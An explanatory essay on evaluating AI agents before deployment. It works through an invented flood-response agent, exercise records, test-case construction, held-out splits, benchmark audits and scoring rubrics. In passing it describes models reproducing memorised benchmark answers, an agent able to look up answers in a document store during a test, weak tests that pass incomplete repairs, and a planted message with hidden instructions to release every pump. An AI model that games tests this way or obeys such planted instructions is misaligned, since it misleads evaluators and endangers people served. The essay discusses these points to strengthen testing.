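# Evaluating AI agents before deployment: test datasets from operational exercises, scoring rubrics, agent and system tests, and the decision to authorize

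## What an evaluation baseline is and why agents need one

An AI agent is software in which a trained model works through a task over many steps, choosing at each step what to look up, which tool to use and whether to stop. Before an organisation lets an agent act in its operations, someone has to decide whether the evidence about the agent's behaviour is good enough. An evaluation baseline is the fixed set of test cases, written scoring criteria (rubrics), comparison results and minimum scores used to make that decision. The organisation uses it before deployment and again after changes to the system.

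Companies already use agents to process insurance claims and help engineers diagnose failures in online services, and armed forces are buying them too. In June 2026 the United States Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) starts from that announcement and examines how much confidence current test methods can justify. Nobody can hold a department to such a promise unless it has written down beforehand what the tests must show.

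An invented civil example illustrates the distinctions. A river district's emergency office wants to deploy a flood-response agent. The agent reads situation reports, proposes how to allocate boats, pumps and shelter places, and can place temporary holds so that nobody else commits the same resources. It cannot send anything out itself, because a duty officer must approve any release. In the full system, it works with a weather agent, which supplies forecasts, and a transport agent, which reports on roads and routes. All figures in the example are illustrative.

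### Model, agent and deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels. The model is the trained AI that reads, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and the loop that lets it act over many steps. The deployed system is one or more agents with their data feeds, other software, human operators and working procedures. For the flood office, the model might be a general-purpose language model from a commercial developer. The agent is that model plus access to the equipment register and the power to place holds. The deployed system also includes the weather and transport agents, the duty officer and the approval procedure.

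A good score for the model is weak evidence about the agent, because the software around the model (its "scaffold" or "harness") determines what information the model receives, which tools it can call and what happens after an error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only this software changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference here as changing the model. This is a position paper, and many of its cases come from public leaderboards and developers' reports, so the 9.5-point difference does not indicate the typical effect.

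Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put the same problem in statistical form, with results from 22 benchmarks. They measure the reliability of a ranking as

signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance).

Signal is the variation in scores that bears on the intended conclusion. Noise is variation that can reorder the ranking without bearing on it. Which is which depends on the purpose: a lucky fit between a model and its scaffold is signal to a buyer choosing a complete agent, and noise to a researcher ranking models. Reliability ran from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. More tasks would not close that gap. The noise from the fit between model and scaffold shrinks only when evaluators try more scaffolds, so that even with unlimited tasks a model ranking on one benchmark cannot be more reliable than

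model variance ÷ (model variance + model–scaffold variance ÷ number of scaffolds).

If the two variances are equal and the data cover two scaffolds, the ceiling is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. On the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues analysed, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. The flood office should therefore test the agent it plans to deploy, with the scaffold it plans to use.

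Evidence about the agent does not carry over to the deployed system either. When testers examine the flood agent alone, they write its inputs. In the full system, part of its input is a summary written by the weather agent, perhaps in words that no tester anticipated. Outputs that are each sound can also conflict when combined. For example, the flood agent may send pumps east on the assumption that a bridge stays open while the transport agent plans for its closure. The duty officer's job also changes from working out the allocation to reviewing one, which can go wrong in different ways. Richard and colleagues make this argument for military staffs. They acknowledge that they ran no experiments and inferred most of it from the properties of agents and existing test methods. Their argument is therefore a reason to test the whole system, but it is not evidence of how often whole systems fail.

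### Testing, evaluation and authorization

Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the "determination to field", here called authorization, though people often use "testing" for everything that happens between building a system and switching it on. Testing generates data about behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. For authorization, an authority that is usually outside the test organisation weighs that judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and accepts the remaining risk if it authorizes the system.

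Suppose the flood office runs its agent 200 times, and in six runs the agent holds pumps that a hospital has already reserved. Testing produces the logs of those runs. An evaluator who applies a rule that no such hold is tolerable concludes that the agent fails. The authorizing official, with the flood season a month away, might refuse deployment or might permit it with the agent's power to place holds switched off. The official should not rewrite the rule after seeing the six runs, and keeping testing, evaluation and authorization separate makes that harder to do unnoticed.

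El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, draw a different boundary, between risk assessment and evaluation. Risk assessment identifies possible harms and what the organisation will accept, while evaluation tests whether the failures occur, how often and under which conditions. They call evaluation "decisional" because its results lead to deployment, rollback or escalation. This is compatible with having a separate authorizing official, as long as the organisation sets its thresholds first. An automatic rule can block a release that fails to meet a threshold, but someone still has to be accountable for the threshold and for the cases that the tests did not cover.

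Making a decision from test data also requires an argument. Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case as claims about what must hold, evidence from observation, and an argument for why evidence from the test conditions supports a claim about the system in service. Based on their review of documented testing practices, they consider the argument the weakest of these parts for agents. For example, if the flood agent passed every test but all the tests took place with working telephones, the results would not show that it works when telephones are down.

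### Three meanings of "baseline"

A manager who asks for "the baseline" may want any of three things, and an evaluation baseline has to contain them all.

One kind of baseline is a minimum standard, the level of performance below which the organisation will not deploy the agent. The organisation has to set this level from its risk assessment rather than from a survey of how well current systems perform, because the level depends on how much harm an error would do.

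Another baseline is the performance of people, or of the process that the agent would replace. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human abilities, recommends that people do the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It also proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a comparison with people in general, but the flood office needs a comparison with its own duty officers, working with the equipment register and maps they normally have, because their work will change.

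The value of comparing an AI with people depends on details that summaries tend to leave out. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. Developers without a human comparison should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment. Both rules would apply to operational agents with little change.

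"Baseline" can also mean the stored results of a known version, against which engineers check later versions. El Filali and Bedar call this non-regression testing and compare it to the unit tests that programmers run after each edit. The change in score matters more here than the score itself. If a model drops 20 points on a familiar benchmark after a change to its training data, something has broken.

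A single stored run is a poor baseline for an agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small example with 15 customer-service tasks. One model under one scaffold scored 0.733, then 0.867 when the full test was rerun with identical settings, a difference of two tasks. An engineer who had changed a prompt between the runs could easily have credited that change with the gain. On the same tasks, the largest effect of changing the scaffold was four tasks. A usable baseline therefore needs enough repeated runs to show how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

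An agent that carries information from one session to the next can behave differently in March than it did in January, even if nobody has installed a new version. Richard and colleagues found that current regression practice is tied to declared software releases and has no method for such a case. The flood office would therefore have to decide for itself when to renew the record, for example after each major incident.

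Comparing an agent with the present process, the minimum standard and the reference record can lead to different conclusions. If duty officers reach an acceptable allocation in 70 of 100 cases, the agent does so in 80, and the office has set its minimum at 90, the agent beats the present process but fails the standard. An updated version that scores 85 improves on the reference record but still fails the standard. Refusing the agent leaves the district with a process that is right only 70 times in 100, which is a strong objection to refusal if the officers and the agent make similar kinds of errors. The objection is much weaker if the officers' errors are mostly delays and the agent's include sending boats down a street with live power lines. For this reason, a minimum standard usually needs separate limits for critical errors, those so serious that good performance elsewhere must not offset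 them.

### Why general benchmarks cannot supply them

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a common scoring method. Published benchmark results are a reasonable way to shortlist agents, and buying an agent based on them would cost far less than building test cases. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, raises the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. They add that even if a result generalizes to new tasks of the same kind, this does not show that the benchmark represents real-world uses.

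Benchmark designers also want to leave room for progress. El Filali and Bedar, following Ofir Press, the creator of the software benchmark SWE-bench, recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. An acceptance test instead needs situations that competent staff handle and a minimum acceptable level of performance. Neither a score of 8% on a very hard benchmark nor a score of 95% on one with little room left for improvement shows whether the flood agent will double-book a pump.

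Some of what the office needs is not public. No general benchmark contains its equipment register, its approval rules, the performance of its duty officers or its view of which mistakes are unforgivable. Commercial teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reported similar problems. They said that regulated fields lack public data, that collecting and labelling their own sometimes took months, and that tests built for one deployment were hard to reuse in another.

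### How often teams make the comparison

Pan and colleagues also asked people who build agents whether they had compared them with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or human work. They ran the survey between July and October 2025, recruiting through events and a course linked to the University of California, Berkeley, a practitioners' meetup and professional networks. Of the 306 valid responses, they focused on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. Among respondents with deployed systems, 39% had made such a comparison and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. By subtraction, about 35% said that alternatives might exist but that they had not formally compared them.

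These percentages are probably based on few answers. Every question was optional, this one came in an additional part of the questionnaire, and the paper doesn't say how many people answered it. A related question about evaluation methods drew 31 answers, and 12 out of 31 is 38.7%, the unrounded figure in the paper's appendix. Respondents chose which system to describe, and the invitation suggested the one they knew best or the most developed, which if anything should make the results look too favorable. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their findings as fixed estimates of prevalence.

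The 26% also needs care because it reflects builders' opinions of their own products. Those respondents chose the answer that alternatives do not exist and that their system provides "truly novel functionality". The interviews suggest that at least some comparisons are missing because the existing process is hard to measure. An agent often replaces a mix of staff procedures, old software and document stores, as with one human-resources agent that took over from a combination of people and programs. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on live trials of alternative versions, user feedback and monitoring in service. These methods are often acceptable for a software company, but a flood office that relied on them would be testing its agent during real floods.

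The office has records from operational exercises, which most of those teams lacked. In these exercises, staff in emergency services and armed forces handle a planned scenario as if it were real, and the records show what people knew and what they chose. The office can turn those choices into test cases, write rubrics and check that its graders apply them consistently. Testers then run the agent alone, followed by the assembled system with its operators. The results go to the authorizing official, who permits, limits or refuses deployment under whatever official requirements apply.

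## Turning exercise records into test cases

An exercise produces several kinds of record, some much more useful than others for testing an agent. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), published by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes in detail a model for such exercises. Planners begin with objectives that an observer can check. In one example, city staff must alert the public to a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it.

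The planners then write a timeline called the master scenario events list. It contains injects, which are the messages or events that controllers introduce at set times. Each entry gives the time, sender, recipient, message, the response the planners expect and the objective it serves, with space for controllers to note what happened. A separate document, the "ground truth", sets out the facts of the scenario so that controllers do not contradict one another.

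During the exercise, observers record decisions and actions using guides that list the tasks to watch, while messages and tool logs accumulate. Afterwards, evaluators merge these sources into a single account of who did what, when, where and how. FEMA calls this step event reconstruction and uses a separate analysis to examine why people acted as they did. An after-action report then lists strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions.

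The after-action report is usually the easiest of these documents to get. FEMA has a standard form for it, and some of its grants require one. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimates 471 responses a year from 253 state, local and tribal governments on that form and two related ones. But the report is probably the least useful document for building tests, because it gives conclusions about performance, whereas a test case needs what someone knew at a given moment and the options still open to them. That information is in the message logs and observers' notes.

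Exercises in which staff carry out the response are a better source of test cases for an agent that acts through tools than exercises in which they only discuss it. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) describes sessions in which teams discuss how to respond to a crisis as prepared emails or news articles arrive. Records of these sessions show what people said they would do. When staff actually move boats and update registers, the record also shows what they did and how long it took.

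### From a decision to a test case

FEMA designed its program to improve preparedness, so the program has no procedure for turning exercise records into AI tests. The flood office has to develop one, but benchmark developers have already solved parts of the problem.

Suppose that in the office's seventh exercise a river is rising and the duty officer has four boats. By 14:20 a care home to the east and a school to the west have both asked for help. At 14:31 she sends three boats east. At 15:05 the controllers close Mill Bridge, as they had planned from the start, which strands the three boats on the far side. The after-action report criticizes her allocation of the boats.

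The first step is to choose decision points. This one qualifies because the agent would have to make the same kind of choice, the options had different consequences, and the record is detailed enough to reconstruct the situation. The events list is a good place to start because it links expected actions to objectives, but the logs will also contain decisions that no planner anticipated. Using only after-action reports would yield mainly errors and notable successes, and would miss the routine choices that make up most of a duty officer's day.

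Next, the office works out what the officer could have known at 14:20. The planned times in the events list are unreliable for this, because FEMA tells controllers not to interrupt when players act earlier than expected. The message logs give actual times, but a log may show when a message arrived and not when anyone read it. Suppose the highways department wrote at 14:05 that engineers were about to inspect Mill Bridge, and the officer opened the message at 14:40. The agent would read the message at once, so it belongs in the test case. If the office also wants to compare the agent with its officers, it must record that this officer decided without having read the message.

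Some of what a player knew won't be in any log. She may have heard something over the radio, or known from experience that the bridge closes whenever the river passes a certain mark. Interviews can recover some of this. FEMA recommends a discussion with players right after the exercise, when memories are fresh, but by then everyone knows that the bridge closed. So a warning that appears only in those interviews deserves less trust than one with a timestamp.

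Removing hindsight requires deleting the after-action report, the controllers' plan, the ground truth document, later versions of maps and any summary written after 14:20. A file name such as "bridge closure final" can reveal as much as the file itself. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which uses invented military planning documents, withholds the documents that a staff would produce later and checks before every run that none is present.

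Choosing which documents to include can also give away the answer. If 83 messages had arrived by 14:20 and the test case includes only the five that matter, the office has already done much of the agent's work. *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reconstruct cyberattacks from security logs, addresses this by providing clean, noisy and raw versions of each case. Its reference answers cite 1,533 log items and leave another 11,300 uncited, but according to its documentation, uncited items are not necessarily harmless. The flood office should likewise be careful about marking an agent down for relying on a message that no expert mentioned.

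The test case must also specify tools and permissions. The officer could dispatch boats and telephone the depot, but the flood agent can only place holds, not send anything out, and may have no way to telephone anyone. The office can add a simulated depot line if the deployed agent will have one. Without that line, a case in which the right choice depended on a phone call tests whether the agent recognizes that it lacks information. The office must also restore the equipment register to its state at 14:20, since the live copy will show where every boat ended up.

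| Part of the case | In the exercise record | Given to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 83 received, 61 opened by the officer | All 83, with their arrival times |
| Mill Bridge | Controllers' plan to close it at 15:05 | Only the 14:05 notice of an inspection |
| Equipment register | Final version, with all later changes | A copy restored to 14:20 |
| Powers | Hold boats, dispatch them, telephone the depot | Place holds and propose an allocation |
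| Officer's choice | Three boats east at 14:31 | Nothing |

Experts then decide which responses are acceptable. They should see only the agent's version of the case and answer it independently before agreeing on a range. They should not simply adopt the officer's choice, which may have been wrong, or the "expected participant response" in the events list, which the planners wrote knowing about the bridge. Here the experts might accept any allocation that sends at least one boat each way and keeps one in reserve. They might also accept three boats east if the agent asks about the bridge first, and treat leaving the care home with no boat as a critical error. If the experts cannot agree on a range, the case may still be useful for discussion, but it should not count towards a pass mark.

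Each case also needs a record of its origin that identifies the exercise and the entry in the events list, describes the conditions of play, and shows which details came from logs and which somebody reconstructed. Staff who did not take part in the exercise then try the case and report anything missing or contradictory. After corrections, the office gives the case a version number and freezes it before the agent sees it. *DiagChain* publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that anyone can check that a later test used the same inputs.

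The office's 12 exercises, with 20 decision points each, give 240 test cases. If three experts each spend half an hour on every case, the work will take 360 hours of their time, not including writing detailed rubrics. The office may prefer to convert only a few of the exercises so that it can do them well.

### When the agent chooses differently

The record of the seventh exercise shows only what happened after the officer sent three boats east, not what would have happened if she had sent two. Every later message, including the stranded crews' request for help, depends partly on her choice. If the agent sends two boats and the test continues with the recorded messages, the agent will soon receive a message from a crew it never sent.

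An agent's decisions quickly diverge from the exercise record. Suppose that at each decision the agent has an 80% chance of choosing what the officer chose, independently of the other decisions. After 20 decisions, the chance that it is still on the recorded path is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Many of its different choices may be just as good as the officer's, so divergence alone doesn't mean the agent performed poorly.

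Exercise controllers face the same difficulty with people. When players don't take an expected action, controllers can send what FEMA calls a contingency inject, an extra message that gives the players another chance to meet the objective. This keeps an exercise useful for training, but in a test of an agent it would hide the consequences of a failure. The office should therefore record any such prompt and still count the original omission.

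The simplest solution is to end the test after one decision. The agent receives the situation as it stood at 14:20 and proposes an allocation, which graders compare with the experts' range. All 240 cases can work this way, and the office can easily rerun them whenever the agent changes. But every case starts from a situation that the officers' earlier decisions created. An agent that would commit too many pumps in the morning never faces the shortage this would cause by the afternoon.

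The test can go further with an umpire, an expert who decides what follows from each of the agent's actions and tells the agent what it now sees. Umpires can handle proposals that nobody foresaw, such as borrowing a boat from a sailing club. But they are slow and expensive, and two umpires may disagree about whether the club would lend the boat. If two versions of an agent get different results, the office has to work out whether the agent or the umpire caused the difference.

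A simulator calculates the consequences instead. It can run the same flood hundreds of times and treat every version of the agent the same way. It is better suited to modelling water levels and travel times than the willingness of neighbouring districts to help. Its errors also become errors in the test. If simulated boats never need fuel, for example, an agent can score well with a plan that would leave real boats without fuel by evening. The office can check the simulator by feeding in the officers' recorded choices and seeing whether it reproduces what happened in the exercise. But this checks the simulator only for the choices the officers made, and in a well-controlled exercise some of what happened came from the controllers' script.

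The flood office could sensibly use all 240 single decisions for breadth and one long run from each exercise for depth. In the long runs, the simulator would handle water and transport, and an umpire would decide how people and other agencies responded. The office should report the two sets of results separately, because twelve long runs are too few to measure average performance well but may reveal mistakes that build up over several hours.

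### Covering the operating envelope

Even 240 test cases may cover only a narrow range of conditions. Richard and colleagues point out that testers need to bound or divide up the possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent the whole, but don't need to list every one. Testers can divide up the operating envelope, which is the declared set of tasks, conditions, tools and permissions for which the office wants to use the agent.

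Suppose the office's envelope includes three kinds of flood, day and night, three states of the telephone network, and neighbouring districts that either can or cannot help. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. The office's 240 cases average almost seven per combination, but if these conditions stay the same throughout each exercise, 12 exercises can cover at most 12 combinations, leaving at least 24 with no cases. Nine exercises designed to cover the envelope would be enough to include every pair of conditions at least once. Past exercises were designed to train staff, so the office should expect gaps and either fill them or narrow the envelope.

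Exercises also contain far more disasters than ordinary service does, which helps reveal critical errors but makes the raw score a misleading estimate of average performance. Suppose 60 of the 240 cases involve a dam release, although dam releases account for only 2% of real decisions. If the agent responds acceptably in half of those cases and in 90% of the others, its raw score is 80%. Weighted by how often each situation occurs in service, the score is about 89%. The office needs the weighted score to judge everyday usefulness, but it should also report that the agent fails in half of the dam-release cases, since neither score shows this.

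The same problem affects published benchmarks. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 136 military scenarios taken from historical conflicts. In just over half, one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.83 for decision quality in evenly matched conflicts, 0.71 in moderately unequal ones and 0.51 in the most unequal. Its average across all the scenarios is about 0.63, but it would be 0.68 if the three groups were weighted equally. Li and colleagues defend their mix as a reflection of modern conflicts, which is reasonable for their purpose, but an organization that expects a different mix would have to recalculate the average.

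If the records contain no example of an important condition, experts can alter an existing case to include it. *WARBENCH* does this by removing between 20% and 80% of the sentences in a scenario, or by replacing facts with contradictory reports. Random deletion is easy to repeat, but communications seldom fail that way. When a telephone exchange floods, every message from one part of the district stops. The flood office could make a more realistic case by removing all messages from the eastern depot after 13:00. It could then ask the experts to reconsider the acceptable range, since the right answer may have changed.

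### Keeping some cases unseen

Developers will use some of the cases to improve the agent's instructions and tools. The office needs to hold others back, because an agent tuned on a set of cases can do well on them without having improved in general. Choosing 60 of the 240 cases at random to hold back would leak information, because cases from the same exercise share a map, a storm and a set of resources, and one case often reveals the answer to another. For example, the 15:10 case from the seventh exercise begins with Mill Bridge closed, so a developer who has worked on it knows what is coming in the 14:20 case. With a random split, there is about a 97% chance that all 12 exercises will have cases in both sets.

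The office should instead hold back three complete exercises, which also gives 60 cases. Altered versions of a case must stay with the exercise they came from, and if the office reused a scenario in two years, it should hold back both exercises or neither. The held-out results then depend on only three storms, which affects how much confidence the 60 results can support and is a good reason to choose three exercises that differ from one another.

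Models may also have seen the cases during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence of this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, each with a description of a fault and tests for checking the repair. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID.

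Models are less likely to have trained on private exercise records than on public software, although the office may have published an after-action report or discussed the exercise in a council meeting. OpenAI recommends password protection for published test sets and strict use of canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that mark a document for exclusion from training data. Li and colleagues also tried to detect memorization by giving models the beginning of each scenario and discarding the scenario if the continuation matched the historical record. Their second, statistical test requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, so they could run it only on open models, and the screening of closed models was weaker.

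An agent can also find the answers during the test. If the office's document store contains the report on the seventh exercise, a flood agent that can search the store can look up what happened to Mill Bridge. Checking the model's training data would not reveal this. The office has to test the agent with a copy of the store from before the exercise, and read the logs to see what the agent retrieved.

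Secrecy protects the test cases but makes them harder to use. FEMA tells planners to mark sensitive documents and separate classified from unclassified information during an exercise. If the office sends its held-out cases to a commercial model over the internet, the developer receives a copy. The office therefore needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the cases or training on them, or a model that runs on the office's own computers. Outsiders also cannot check results from cases they are not allowed to see. One compromise is to let an independent reviewer inspect the cases under confidentiality and to publish a few retired cases.

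The staff also have an interest in secrecy. FEMA advises observers to work in a "non-attribution environment", where they don't link observations to named people. Officers who took part on that understanding may object if their decisions later appear beside an AI's scores. The office should remove names and ask for consent, especially in a small district where everyone knows who was on duty.

### How realistic are exercises?

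Planners build exercises so that participants can show what they can do. FEMA says that a scenario should be realistic and challenging "so participants can meet the objectives", and the events list is partly there to ensure that the necessary events happen. In a real flood, the crucial message may never arrive, or there may be no good option. An agent that has learned from exercises that every message matters could waste hours in a real flood when most messages are unimportant.

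FEMA also wants planners to label messages and documents clearly as exercise material. This prevents a false alarm from reaching the public, but an agent might respond differently to a message headed "exercise". The test should use ordinary headings and run in an isolated environment, where the agent cannot contact anyone outside. The office can then compare a sample of messages from real floods with the exercise messages for length, frequency and errors. If the real messages are much messier, good results on the exercise cases will overstate how well the agent will perform in a real flood.

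Exercise records provide timestamped evidence, hard to get elsewhere, of how competent people work with the organization's own procedures and equipment. Few published datasets seem to use such records. The nearest example that Li and colleagues mention is WGSR-Bench, a test of strategic reasoning that uses replays of wargames. Secrecy and the amount of expert work involved probably explain much of the shortage. With so few datasets, there is little direct evidence on how well test cases from exercises predict an agent's performance in service.

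Historical cases are the closest alternative. *WARBENCH* combines the Correlates of War project's data on national military capabilities, a database of conflict events from 1989 to 2023, Red Cross legal cases and material from targeted searches. Li and colleagues used an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to cross-check facts and resolve contradictions between sources. They then arranged the material by wargaming criteria and added legal dilemmas based on Red Cross precedents. Finally, experts reviewed each scenario and replaced the names of countries, places and people. Where a war lasted for years or involved more than 100,000 personnel, the researchers selected one local engagement, such as the Handan campaign of 1945 in China.

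Unlike exercises, these scenarios are based on real events. But historical databases contain what researchers established afterwards, which may differ greatly from what a commander knew at the time. The event database also starts 44 years after the Handan campaign, so the details of that scenario presumably came from the additional searches. The added legal dilemmas make the scenarios better tests of compliance with the law but less faithful to the historical record. Li and colleagues intend *WARBENCH* for research and forbid its use in operational deployment, so it could not serve as an acceptance test. For the flood office, logs from its own past floods would be a better historical source, provided the office removes hindsight from them just as carefully.

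Experts can also write cases from scratch, as they did for *MA-Bench*. They can then control the difficulty and cover the 24 or more combinations that the flood exercises missed. But invented cases contain only the complications their writers think of, so they can miss the kinds of surprises found in real records, such as an officer leaving a crucial message unopened for 35 minutes.

Testers can also start with a list of risks. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes recording everything an agent can do and linking each capability to a risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. Testers then write a scenario for each link. For example, if a medical agent has access to patient records, the scenario might test whether it reveals a patient's identity while summarizing a case. The scenarios form a "scenario bank", and the test results contribute to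 a score for how well the agent's safeguards cover the listed risks.

The flood office's exercises would almost certainly miss some of these risks. Nobody in a flood rehearsal sends the duty officer a message with hidden instructions to release every pump, because it wouldn't work on a person, but a scenario bank would include such a message. However, a high coverage score means only that the safeguards worked against risks on the list, and Khan and colleagues say that the score has to change as the list grows. The list also doesn't show what a good allocation of boats looks like. The office should therefore draw its test cases for ordinary decisions from exercises and past floods, use the risk list to find threats specific to AI, and commission invented cases for the remaining gaps.

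### Auditing the test cases

A wrong test case can fail a good agent or pass a bad one, and expert review does not reliably catch such cases. Three experts examined each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and 500 were kept. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500, choosing those that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

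That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because the audit concentrated on tasks where something had gone wrong. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may contain more. The research organization Epoch AI did its own review and also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Test cases built from exercise records can have similar faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function to have the name the original programmer had chosen, which the task description never mentioned. The flood office would make the same mistake if it accepted only the officer's exact allocation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three. Similarly, an after-action report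 may criticize an officer for failing to warn a neighbouring district, even though the test case covers only the allocation of boats.

In the same publication, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew that advice later in 2026, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

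By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, sound tasks could have contributed at most 70 percentage points to that score, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers reported weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. OpenAI has an interest in these results because the benchmark ranks its models, but it was also retracting its own recommendation.

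OpenAI traces many of the faults to the original task descriptions and tests, which programmers wrote to collaborate with one another, often over long discussions, and never meant to stand alone. Exercise records have the same weakness. An entry such as "boats as agreed" was clear to the people in the room, but someone reading it later wouldn't know what they had agreed.

Checking the documents alone will not find every fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that compares a benchmark's instructions, software, tests and other parts with one another. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks that experts had already checked several times, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In the flood office's cases, such an audit might find that the instructions mention six pumps while the restored register lists five.

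A small share of faulty cases can decide whether an agent passes. If 30 of the 240 flood cases rejected sound answers, an agent that made no mistakes would score 87.5% and miss the office's 90% minimum. The office would then have good reason to check the cases the agent failed, but if it checks only those, every correction will raise the score, and cases that passed a poor answer will go uncorrected. The audit should come before the agent's official test and include a random sample of passes as well as failures from trial runs. If someone finds a fault later, the office should issue a new version of the case and rescore every system it tested on the old one.

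## Writing rubrics and anchoring examples

The experts' acceptable range shows which allocations are sound, but graders also need a rubric to score a written proposal. Suppose that in the 14:20 case the flood agent proposes sending two boats east to the care home and one west to the school, and keeping one in reserve. It explains its reasons clearly but doesn't mention that engineers are about to inspect Mill Bridge. One grader may admire the allocation, while another marks the proposal down heavily for leaving out the inspection. The office has to decide in its rubric how much that omission matters before anyone starts grading.

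### Overall ratings, graded scales and pass/fail items

With the simplest rubric, a grader reads the proposal and gives it one overall rating, such as 4 out of 5. This is quick, and it lets an experienced grader react to things nobody thought to list, such as a plan whose parts are each reasonable but don't fit together. But two graders can agree on a 4 for opposite reasons, and if the next version of the agent gets a 3, its developers won't know what to fix.

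Graded scales score each aspect of a decision separately. The same proposal might get 5 for allocation, 2 for use of information and 4 for explanation. Li and colleagues score tactical decisions this way under four headings (target selection, resource allocation, timing and force preservation) and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 1. They leave legal constraints out of that total and separately report the share that a model's recommendations respected and the share that the model mentioned. Comparing the two helps to distinguish a model that knowingly obeyed a rule from one that happened not to break it. Within the tactical total, though, a high score for timing can still offset a low score for force preservation. Graders will also differ on what separates a 2 from a 3 unless the rubric describes each level.

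A list of pass/fail items replaces the levels with narrow questions, such as whether the proposal sends at least one boat to the care home. Each answer needs little judgment, and developers can see from the failed items what is missing. But the list shifts work from the graders to the people who write it. If 12 items take two hours to write and check for each case, the flood office's 240 cases need 480 hours of expert time, on top of the 360 hours for the acceptable ranges. Pass/fail items may also give a vague warning about the bridge the same credit as a precise one. An agent that solves the problem in a way the experts did not foresee may fail items that are irrelevant to its solution.

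Pass/fail items are the best main scoring method for the flood office because it will run the same cases many times and needs to know what changed. It should also have experts give an overall rating to a sample of answers. If experienced officers dislike some proposals that pass nearly every item, the list is missing a criterion.

### How exercise evaluators already score

The office's exercise evaluators already have a rating scale. Evaluators in the US programme start from capability targets, each combining a critical task, a quantity and a time limit. FEMA gives the example of containing hazardous releases from a certain number of sites within a certain time. For the flood office, a target might be to evacuate 40 residents within two hours.

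HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) defines four ratings. "Performed without challenges" means staff achieved the objective without harming other activities, adding to health or safety risks, or departing from plans, rules and laws. "Performed with some challenges" means staff met the same conditions, but evaluators saw ways they could be more effective or efficient. "Performed with major challenges" means staff achieved the objective but did not meet at least one of the other conditions. "Unable to be performed" means staff did not achieve the objective.

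These definitions are more useful than bare numbers because each rating has stated conditions. But their order puts achieving the objective above everything else. A crew that evacuates the care home by driving past live power lines gets "major challenges", a higher rating than a crew gets for refusing the route and running out of time. This order does little harm in a training programme, where the evaluator's notes explain the rating and the staff discuss it afterwards. In an acceptance test for an agent, the office might well want to rank the refusal higher.

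Evaluators also have to combine ratings. HSEEP's *Collecting Data Using Exercise Evaluation Guides* tells them to rate each target, then consider those ratings together and assign one rating to the whole capability, which leaves room for judgment. In a template from Secure Community Network (2024), a Jewish security organization in North America, evaluators average the points instead. If the best rating is worth four points and the worst is worth one, three perfect targets and one complete failure average 3.25, which hides the failure.

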